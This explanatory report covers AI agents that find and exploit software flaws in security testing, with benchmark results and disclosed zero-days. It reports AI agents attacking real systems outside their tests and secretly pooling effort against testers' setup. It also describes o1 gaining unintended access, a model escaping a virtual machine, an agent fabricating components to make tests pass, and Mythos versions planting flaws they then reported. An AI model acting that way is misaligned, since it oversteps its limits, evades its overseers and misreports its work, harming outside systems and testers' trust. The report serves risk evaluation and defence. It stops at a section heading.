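# AI models that find and exploit software vulnerabilities on their own during security testing, and how they differ from conventional malware

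## From chatbots to agents that act on software

Since 2024, AI developers and organisations that evaluate their models have reported AI models that find software flaws and use them to break into computer systems, without a person directing each step. Most of these reports come from security tests, in which a developer gives a model a practice target to measure its abilities. In the summer of 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that models under test had attacked real systems or people outside the test. Attackers have long used malware, which is software, such as a virus or worm, that someone writes to do harm or gain access without permission. The new systems differ from malware mainly in how they arrive at their next action.

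The systems in these reports are large language models, the same kind of program that answers questions in a chatbot. A chatbot returns only text, so someone who asks it how to install a program has to type in the commands it suggests and report any errors back to it. In an agent, the model runs the commands and reads the results itself, because a developer has connected it to tools such as a command line or a web browser. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and adds that an agent with a command line can do whatever its user could do by typing commands.

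Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model directs its own steps, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand. Both can use tools, so tools alone do not make a system an agent. An engineer can read a workflow's code and list what the system might do, but much of what an agent does is determined only while it runs.

### The agent loop

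Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's software agent, carries out a task. The user states a goal. The harness, which is the software around the model, puts the goal into a prompt with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness carries out the request, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model revises its plan using the output and requests another action. This repeats until the model replies with a message to the user instead of a tool request.

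The model only produces text, and the harness carries out the actions. Whoever builds the harness decides which actions are available and how much of each result the model receives.

An early form of the pattern appeared in *ReAct* (2022), which proposed mixing written reasoning with actions. It expands the agent's set of possible actions from *A* to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. The model can write a thought, which doesn't affect the outside world or return a result, or it can act and observe what happens.

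The command line suits this loop well. In *Terminal Agents*, a survey of such systems, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out that commands return text, such as error messages, logs, and exit codes (numbers that show whether a program succeeded or failed). A language model can read this text directly, whereas on a graphical screen it has to infer the state of the computer from the layout. Commands also make lasting changes, so later actions build on earlier ones, including any mistakes.

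### A harmless example

Suppose a user asks an agent to get a small open-source program running, one that draws charts from weather records. The agent reads the project's instructions and plans to install the program, start it and run its tests. It runs the install command, but the installation stops partway with an error message about a missing component for reading map files. The harness passes the message back to the agent, which finds the component in a public catalogue, installs it and repeats the original installation, this time successfully. Then it starts the program on a sample file and runs the tests. If the chart appears and the tests pass, it reports success; if a new error turns up, the loop repeats. The error message gave the agent enough information to fix the installation, even though nobody had told it about the map component or written a rule for its absence.

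Real installations are less tidy. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up DataHub, a project written in several programming languages. At its seventh step, the agent successfully installed a component that the web interface runs on, but that version lacked an older function the interface still needed. Nothing failed until the agent tested the interface at the fourteenth step. Undoing the latest command would not have helped, because the cause was seven steps back. As Li and colleagues note, an installer can confirm only that a component was installed. Whether the whole program works becomes clear at or near the end of the setup.

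Researchers have measured how much the feedback helps by removing it. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) reports that a setup agent succeeded with 44 code repositories, but with only 11 when its designers stopped it from repeatedly improving on earlier attempts. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, cites a wider gap between two systems for preparing Python projects. An agent that reads errors and revises its steps succeeded in 86.0% of cases, while a conventional tool that works out the required components without trying them succeeded in 6.0%.

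An agent that keeps retrying needs a limit on its attempts and a check on its final result. Bouzenia and Pradel (2024), in *You Name It, I Run It*, allowed their agent 40 commands per attempt and three attempts per project. After a failed attempt, the model reviewed its commands and wrote down lessons for the next one. When the agent declared the job done, the harness checked that the required files existed. If any were missing, the harness listed them for the agent and had it continue. The agent ran the tests of 33 of the 50 projects, at an average of 74 minutes and 16 US cents per project.

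When a task has no legitimate solution, an agent can fake one, which ordinary installers do not do. Matter built four repositories that each needed a component the agent had no legitimate means of getting. With no rule against it, the agent fabricated what was missing and got the tests to pass in all 16 runs. When the prompt expressly forbade such substitutes, the agent still used them in 15 of 24 runs. In a different harness that combined a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem, it used them in none of 16 runs. The samples are small, and the worst outcome at stake was a useless installation. Even so, a written prohibition alone did not stop the agent in most runs, which matters more when the task is to break into something.

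### What time, memory and numbers add

An attack on a defended network can take a skilled person days, so it matters how long a task an agent can complete. The evaluation organisation METR tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. The time horizon describes the difficulty of tasks rather than how long a model can work unattended, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

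Long tasks are hard partly because their steps depend on one another. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where fixing one fault exposes others that make sense only with a record of earlier attempts. The harness has to supply that record. In Codex, it sends the history back to the model each time it calls the model, but the model's context window limits how much text it can handle at once. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls may fill this window. Bolin explains that Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version that represents it, and the agent continues. Errors can also compound over long runs, so Anthropic recommends extensive testing in isolated environments and mentions step limits as a common way to keep control.

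Several agents can share a job. In one common arrangement, a central model splits the task among worker models and combines their results, so one worker can search for information while another tests an idea. OpenAI permits such teamwork in some of its training and tests but intends most of its agents to work in isolation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents on separate tasks found their own way to exchange notes before and during the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. By exchanging notes, they pooled effort and computing power that the testers had meant to keep separate.

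### The terms of a security test

An agent that attacks a computer runs the same loop as one that installs a weather program. It encounters refused logins or crashed programs instead of failed installations, and likewise uses them to narrow down what to try next.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records. An exploit is code, or a series of actions, that makes use of the flaw. A model may be able to find a vulnerability without being able to exploit it. Attackers prize zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Some break-ins need no flaw in the code. A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system, and an intruder who obtains a valid one can log in as its owner.

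Testers measure these skills in two main settings. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player must break into a target and retrieve hidden data, called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's own version, in which the model gets a fictional scenario, learns that the flag is on another machine in the network, and may choose its own method. A cyber range is a simulated network where a player can practise a multi-step attack and a tester can measure how far the player gets. The two settings overlap, since the goal in a range may also be to find protected data.

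Testing takes place in a sandbox, a computer environment meant to isolate whatever runs in it from other systems. A sandbox need not be completely sealed, so an agent inside one may still have internet access. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the July intrusion that its test environment gave agents a command line, a browser and a way to install software, while separate controls governed their network access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's sandbox isolated agents from its other infrastructure but had internet access by design.

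A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a transcript is the record of that run. Testers repeat runs because the same agent can succeed once and fail the next time. METR found that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Testers can establish from a single transcript that a behaviour is possible, but they need many runs to establish how common it is.

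### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Developers fit their public products with cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous security requests, and often switch them off to measure what a model can do. If a model scores low with the filters on, it may lack the skill or the filter may have blocked the request, and a developer who cannot tell which does not know how much it relies on the filter. OpenAI (2026), in its first public notice of the July intrusion, accordingly described its tests as estimates of "maximal cyber capabilities". The company runs such tests before release to decide what protection a model will need. AISI similarly reasons that a capable human attacker would have internet access, so a test without it could understate the danger.

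"Safeguards off" can mean different things. In the tests that led to its three incidents, Anthropic ran its models without classifiers or the usual monitoring, but the models kept their safety training, which teaches them to decline harmful requests. For some other tests, the company uses "helpful-only" versions that also lack this training. In July, OpenAI's models were configured to refuse less often and ran without the standing instructions and automatic review used in its public products. Customers could not buy the models in these configurations. Anthropic states that its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it found, but no one can confirm this from the incidents, which occurred without those safeguards.

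This method relies more heavily on containment. Testers have ordered the agent to attack and removed the filters that would have stopped it, so the sandbox has to keep the exercise away from everyone else's computers. Anthropic accepts that such testing is safe only with proper containment. But developers test before release because they do not yet know what a model can do, so they also cannot be sure how strong a sandbox it needs.

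### Requested exploitation and unsanctioned action

An agent that breaks into the practice machine in a capture-the-flag exercise has done what its testers asked. If it gets stuck and breaks into a real company's server to look for the flag, it has taken an unsanctioned action, meaning one the testers did not intend to allow, whether or not they explicitly forbade it. An agent can do both in a single run and may use the same techniques for each.

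The definition is based on what the testers intended because their instructions often did not cover the relevant behavior. AISI had not told its agents to refrain from using the open internet against real people, and Anthropic had not limited where its models could look for the flag. The term means only that an agent reached something nobody meant it to touch. It leaves open whether an agent that broke no stated rule is to blame.

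An agent can take unsanctioned actions without escaping. OpenAI's agents exploited a zero-day to get past their controls, but the models in Anthropic's tests used an internet connection that the company and its testing partner had left open by mistake, and AISI had deliberately granted its agents access. It is less clear how the agents understood their situation. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and AISI reports mixed evidence on whether its agents understood that they were acting in the real world. Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the fit between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions, while OpenAI calls its agents' actions misaligned.

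Success against an assigned target shows what a model can do, while an attack on an outside system shows how an agent behaved under particular instructions and barriers. Such an attack may take very little skill. Anthropic's models, for example, got into real companies with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

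## Tests that ask a model to find and exploit flaws

Testers who ask an agent to break into a system also decide how much help to give it. They may supply a flaw and an input that triggers it, only describe the flaw, or name a target and leave the rest to the agent. A success rate means little unless the reader knows how much help the agent got, and one of the earliest studies shows that this help can make a large difference.

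### Early results

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested AI agents on 15 publicly known flaws in real software, many of them in websites. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the public description of each flaw. Without the descriptions, it identified the right flaw about a third of the time but exploited only one (7%). The other models in the study and two conventional scanning programs exploited none. The sample was small, and the agent could search the web, where explanations of known flaws circulate. The 87% therefore measures the agent's ability to exploit flaws using published information, which is much easier than working out an attack from nothing.

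In November 2024 Google reported that its Big Sleep agent had found a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a database program inside most phones and web browsers. Google's security researchers built the agent with the company's DeepMind laboratory. They showed it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that might remain. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release. Google's researchers then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, a standard technique that feeds a program malformed input until something breaks, but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. They nonetheless called their results highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer tailored to the target would probably do at least as well. Big Sleep produced an input that made SQLite crash but did not go on to build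 an attack.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes a capture-the-flag exercise in which the target never started because of a fault in OpenAI's test setup. The o1 model searched the test network for the cause and found a control interface that OpenAI had left exposed by mistake. After failing to repair the target, it used the interface to start a new copy that output the flag. OpenAI considered this benign and similar to the troubleshooting it expects of a model that manages computer systems. It also noted that when the goal proved impossible, the model gained more access than the exercise intended and used it to reach the goal in an unexpected way.

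Security companies have had similar experiences with their own agents. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that an agent at the start-up Armadin tried to break out of the machine hosting a basic capture-the-flag exercise because it had reasoned that the flag might be on the system behind that machine. A co-founder of Horizon3, another security company, ran a prototype on his home network, where it logged in to an audio device with the default password. A badly configured firewall then let the prototype out of his network, and it began scanning other people's systems.

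### From a crash to a break-in

Most flaws that fuzzing finds only crash a program. An attacker has to turn the crash into control of the program, usually through a series of steps that each give a little more power over it. In CyberGym, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) with 1,507 tasks, the agent reads about a known flaw and only has to produce an input that triggers it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the triggering input and requires them to extend it into a working exploit.

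ExploitGym has 898 tasks, all built from real vulnerabilities that the software's developers had already fixed. 520 concern ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, such as video and encryption software. Another 185 come from V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and 193 come from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Many of the flaws were found by Google's large fuzzing services, whose records include an input that triggers each one. Where no such input existed, Wang and colleagues had a Claude model write one and checked it by hand. For some of the kernel flaws, they took a complete exploit that someone had submitted to a Google competition and stripped it down until it only triggered the flaw.

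For each task, the agent gets the program's source code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it and a running copy of the program to attack. It doesn't get the developers' fix, which would point to the cause. To succeed, the agent must retrieve a flag that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. The attack must also use the assigned flaw and not an easier one, which a second AI agent checks by reading the transcript. On 58 transcripts that human experts had also judged, one judge agent agreed with the experts on all 58 and another agreed on 56.

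Each agent had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with cyber classifiers off. For the main results, Wang and colleagues also switched off the targets' standard defences, such as shuffling a program's layout in memory so that an attacker can't predict where anything is. They then turned the defences back on and had each agent repeat the tasks it had solved.

| Model | Flags retrieved | Solved through the assigned flaw | Solved again with defences on |
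|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already used to find flaws in widely used software, solved 17% of the ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 13%, at an average cost of about $35 per task attempted. Both scored well ahead of every other model tested. On the Linux kernel, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview, with 22 successes to 12, and no other model had more than one. Kernel flaws are harder to exploit because many depend on split-second timing, and a failed attempt tends to crash the whole machine and leave little information behind. Sceptics of the alarm over Mythos Preview have pointed out that GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of security benchmarks,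 according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Most of the exploits failed when the researchers turned the defences back on. In one run, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line input that crashed only a special debugging version of V8, and in eight stages it got to running code on the normal version. It could no longer do this once the defences were restored. Mythos Preview still solved 45 tasks with the defences on, which security engineers have developed over decades.

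GPT-5.5 retrieved 90 flags, and Mythos Preview 69, by exploiting something other than the assigned flaw. Wang and colleagues do not count these as successes because they want to know how dangerous a particular flaw is, though an attacker would have little reason to care which flaw worked. Usually the agent found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. In rarer cases it abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and searched the program for a new way in.

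Nobody knows the highest achievable score on ExploitGym. Wang and colleagues warn that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, and they don't have a working exploit for every task. Across all their runs, including some with a six-hour limit, at least one model solved each of 239 tasks. Any unsolvable tasks matter beyond the scores, because OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face.

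OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored higher, at 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model. If that figure covers the same 898 tasks, the model solved about 380 of them, including well over a hundred that no model had solved in May.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of exploiting known flaws, so the test can no longer measure improvement. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the answers in its training data, and built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. The model scored 39.0% on these, noze reports. The drop may be partly due to remembered answers on the original test and partly due to the new flaws being harder, but 20 flaws are too few to separate the two effects. The 39% is very unlikely to rest on memorised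 solutions, though, and during the test the model also found and used two zero-days that it had not been assigned.

### Current software with no assigned flaw

Tests on up-to-date software put the agent closer to an attacker's position, because it has to find its own way in. The security company Irregular runs a set of these tests called FrontierCyber on real software and hardware, without planting flaws or preparing a route. The agent gets an objective and may reach it through a new flaw or a known one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, succeeded on 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, Elite. Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's difficulty grades, assigned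 by people, only roughly match how difficult the challenges are for a model.

OpenAI also had experts direct GPT-6 Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI reports that the model found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the underlying computer when the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it reports, the model went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. The company therefore rated the model "Critical", the highest level in its own scheme for security risks. OpenAI does not say how many attempts the model made, so these results show that it can carry out such attacks but not how often it succeeds.

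The security firm Trail of Bits tested whether an AI model could escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one and that testers commonly use as a sandbox. An engineer at the firm asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to get out and read a file on the real computer. According to the firm's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), the first attempt crashed the real computer. The engineer installed the available fixes, and the model got out. He then updated the software further, and it got out again, this time with the help of zero-days. It did not escape from an alternative designed mainly for security, though Trail of Bits says it might have with more time. The test used only one engineer's machine, so it does not yield a success rate, but it undermines the assumption that a virtual machine with current updates will hold a capable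 agent that is trying to escape.

### Simulated company networks

Exploiting one program is usually only one step in a longer attack. An intruder in a company's network has to move from machine to machine, collecting credentials and recovering from dead ends. AISI's cyber ranges test models on this longer task. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network and contains a 32-step attack, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

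Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in April 2026 in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had averaged fewer than two steps with a limit of 10 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached its limit, and the AI Security Institute expects that it would have got further with a higher one.

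The April version failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office computers, so the test didn't properly measure its ability to attack the industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to say how much better the newer version is, but developers evidently can improve a model's hacking ability noticeably without giving the model a new name.

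The AI Security Institute also uses a set of shorter tasks to estimate a time horizon like METR's, but with a stricter 80% reliability requirement. In February 2026 it calculated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. The institute cannot measure well by how much, because only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. It did so with a fortieth of the token budget it had in the ranges.

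AISI needed a harder test, so it spent five months developing Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that test, no weak route planted for the agent to discover, so there is no fixed number of steps to count. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had solved the test in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it.

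| Range | Model | Completed attempts | Budget, or median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
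| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | up to 100 million tokens |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The times and costs for Zero Energy come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The five hours in the title refer to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but a fault in the institute's equipment cut it short. Twelve successes in twelve attempts is a firm result for a test of this kind, because a model that succeeded three times in four would produce this streak only about 3% of the time.

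The two models' way of breaking in surprised AISI as much as the score. They treated the network as an open research problem, forming and testing hypotheses, and built or repaired tools when existing ones fell short. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before. The network took five months to build, and no human team has published a time for breaking into it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) corrects the misreading, which spread with the news, that the model had done in five hours what took people five months.

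Models that anyone can download are following some months behind. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a Chinese model with one that Anthropic released in June, on three new ranges with stronger protections than The Last Ones. The two did about equally well, and neither completed the institute's hardest range. Moonshot AI released Kimi in October and published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, in November. Users can remove the safeguards from a model with published weights, and the developer cannot recall it. Testing Kimi with safeguards off therefore fairly represents what the public can run, unlike testing GPT-6.2 Astra that way.

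### What the tests leave out

Nobody was trying to stop the agent in any of these tests. The Last Ones had no security staff, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no team watching the network and responding. In a company with such a team, somebody might disconnect the machine an intruder was using or cancel its stolen credentials partway through a 15-hour attack. A range without defenders measures whether an agent can find a path through a network, but does not measure whether it would reach the end before somebody noticed or could keep its access afterwards.

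The absence of human defenders in the test weakens the results more for some targets than for others. Zero Energy is much more like a small firm whose alerts nobody reads at night than a bank with staff on watch around the clock. At a median cost of 168 dollars, an attacker could also afford to try many networks and fail at most of them. In April, the AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The Zero Energy results extend that finding to a network with solid technical protection but no people defending it.

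These tests leave out a good part of a real attack, which is gaining access in the first place. In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, the agent starts inside the network. Thesis9 explains that in Zero Energy, a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. An outside attacker has to gain that foothold, often by deceiving an employee, and the ranges have no employees. Zero Energy also lacked cloud services and was smaller than most corporate networks. A larger network offers more openings but is harder to navigate.

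The models in Zero Energy had no internet access either, so they could not look anything up or fetch new tools. In this respect the test was harder than a real attack. The AI Security Institute had tightened its rules on access because agents in one of its July tests had acted against real people, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

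Other features of the tests push scores below what a model could do. ExploitGym allows one attempt and two hours per task, with the same general instructions for nearly every model and no specialised tools. When Wang and colleagues extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks well past the second hour. Some failures were refusals, including 36 tasks that GPT-5.4 declined on safety grounds even though its classifiers were off. The institute calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", which fairly describes the models' skill inside that network. The results are not a minimum for attacks on live companies, because the test had no defenders, and their presence might lower the success rate.

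Safeguards limit what a model will do for users of a public product. With OpenAI's standard filters on and the usual instructions, GPT-5.5 failed every ExploitGym task. The filters stopped it before its first action in 88% of cases, and in the rest it only looked around. Wang and colleagues did not test attempts to get around the filters, which a determined attacker would make.

The evidence about software is stronger than the evidence about organisations. ExploitGym, FrontierCyber and the Trail of Bits test all used real flaws in programs that people rely on, but the company networks were simulations whose designers decided what to include. AISI intends to close part of the gap with the next version of Zero Energy, in which some runs will start outside the network and others from a foothold within it.

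## Claude Mythos Preview and the flaws it found in widely used software

Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, its researchers spent several weeks using the model to search for zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, in operating systems, browsers and other software that people rely on. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that the model had come close to the top score on most of the company's existing tests. Searching for zero-days also meant that the model could not be remembering the answers, whereas in a few tests on known Linux flaws it had referred to published instructions.

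### How the search worked

For each project, the researchers placed the program and its source code in a container, a software environment with no connection to the internet or other systems. They ran Mythos Preview in Claude Code, Anthropic's software agent, with a paragraph of instructions that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, guessed where it might fail and ran the program to test the guess, repeating this as often as necessary. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with a demonstration and steps to reproduce it.

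Each copy of Mythos Preview focused on a different file, because many copies working on the same program would tend to find the same flaw. The model first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines fixed values would get a 1, while one that processes data from the internet or checks logins might get a 5. The copies started with the highest-rated files. Another copy then read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important, which removed flaws that would affect almost nobody.

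People chose the software, built this harness and wrote the instructions. Carlini and colleagues report that the model then found almost all of the flaws without human help. Some attacks took more direction. In the browsers, the model found the flaws and built the first stage of an exploit alone, and the researchers then worked with it to make the attack more serious. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked the model to look overnight for flaws that would let them run code on someone else's machine, and they had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

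The researchers also searched some commercial programs whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview reconstructed a plausible version of the source code from the compiled program, then looked for flaws in it and checked them against the original program. The researchers did this offline and followed the makers' rules for outside security research.

### Checking and disclosure

Most of the findings Anthropic described in detail are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. A standard tool detects such errors as they happen, so false alarms are rare. Logic flaws are harder to confirm. A login page that lets someone in without a password may run without errors, so a person has to decide whether it did what its designers wanted.

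Testers also have to guard against invented findings. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), earlier versions of Mythos Preview occasionally planted a flaw in the copy of the program they were examining and reported it as if it had already been there.

Anthropic hired security professionals to confirm the most serious flaws before it reported them to the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after an open-source project. The contractors reviewed 198 reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic withholds the details of a flaw for up to 135 days after reporting it, while the maintainers work on a fix.

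As of April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so outsiders could examine only a handful. For some of the others, Anthropic published a hash, a short code that identifies the document it was computed from. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can confirm that it is the one the company held in April, though, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the hash proves nothing about the document's contents.

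### What the model found

Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major browser, but they could describe only a few in detail. The table also includes a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes that flaw in an update from May.

| Software | Age of the flaw | What it would let an attacker do | How far the model got |
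|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | 27 years | Crash a machine over the network | Found the flaw |
| FreeBSD, an operating system | 17 years | Take full control of certain servers from the internet without logging in | Complete exploit |
| FFmpeg, video software | 16 years | Crash the program | Found the flaw, which looks hard to exploit further |
| A virtual machine program that Anthropic did not name | Not stated | Corrupt memory on the real computer from inside the virtual one | Tried and failed to build a working exploit |
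| Linux kernel | Not stated | Go from an ordinary user's rights to full control | Nearly a dozen exploits, each combining two to four flaws |
| wolfSSL | Not stated | Forge the certificates that prove a website's identity | Working exploit |
| Major web browsers | Not stated | In one case, take over a visitor's computer through a web page | Exploits, some of which researchers helped to extend |

Anthropic (2026) rates the wolfSSL flaw critical and the FreeBSD flaw high, one level lower, on a public dashboard of its findings. The oldest flaws are not the most dangerous. The OpenBSD flaw could let an attacker crash a machine but not control it, and Carlini and colleagues do not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical. FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world, yet every fuzzer and human reviewer missed the flaw after a 2010 code change turned a mistake from 2003 into a vulnerability.

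The best-documented case of an agent finding and exploiting a flaw on its own involves FreeBSD. Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of files over several hours, found the flaw and produced a working exploit, with no human involvement after the first request. The exploit was easier to write because the usual protections against this kind of memory error happened not to apply to that part of the code. An outside security company later got Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous model, to exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

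Linux held up better against remote attacks. Mythos Preview found several kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans, the kernel's layered defences had kept it from exploiting any of them. Its successful attacks all started from an ordinary user account on the machine.

The search was cheap by the standards of professional security work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but the real price of finding it was the total for all the runs, because nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed.

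Anthropic also claimed in April that the model had found thousands of other flaws of high or critical severity. This figure relied on the model's own ratings, supported by the 198 reviewed reports. By late May, security firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and that serious. The model therefore often overrated the severity of real flaws, which the smaller sample in April had not revealed.

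### The Firefox comparison

Anthropic's most quoted comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 tested how well the models could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed them in the next version. Anthropic asked its models to attack the old version, starting from 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered. It ran five attempts from each group, 250 in all. To succeed, the model had to run its own code and use it to copy a secret.

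Mythos Preview built working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at the same kind of task. Because Anthropic supplied the crashes, the comparison measures how well the models exploit flaws, not how well they find them.

The test ran only Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part that executes code in web pages, inside a program that imitated the browser's process for handling web content. It left out the process sandbox, which keeps an attacker who takes over that process from reaching the rest of the computer, and the browser's other layered defences. An attacker with one of these 181 exploits would have needed at least one more flaw to take over the computer of someone using the real Firefox 147.

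Nearly every successful exploit relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It used four flaws altogether, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

In a broader experiment with similar results, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash they could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control over what the program does next, on ten targets with all current fixes installed. The researchers also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and built working attacks for more than half of them. Attackers can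 learn from a published fix where the flaw was, so users have much less time to update if a model can turn that fix into an exploit within a day.

### A restricted release

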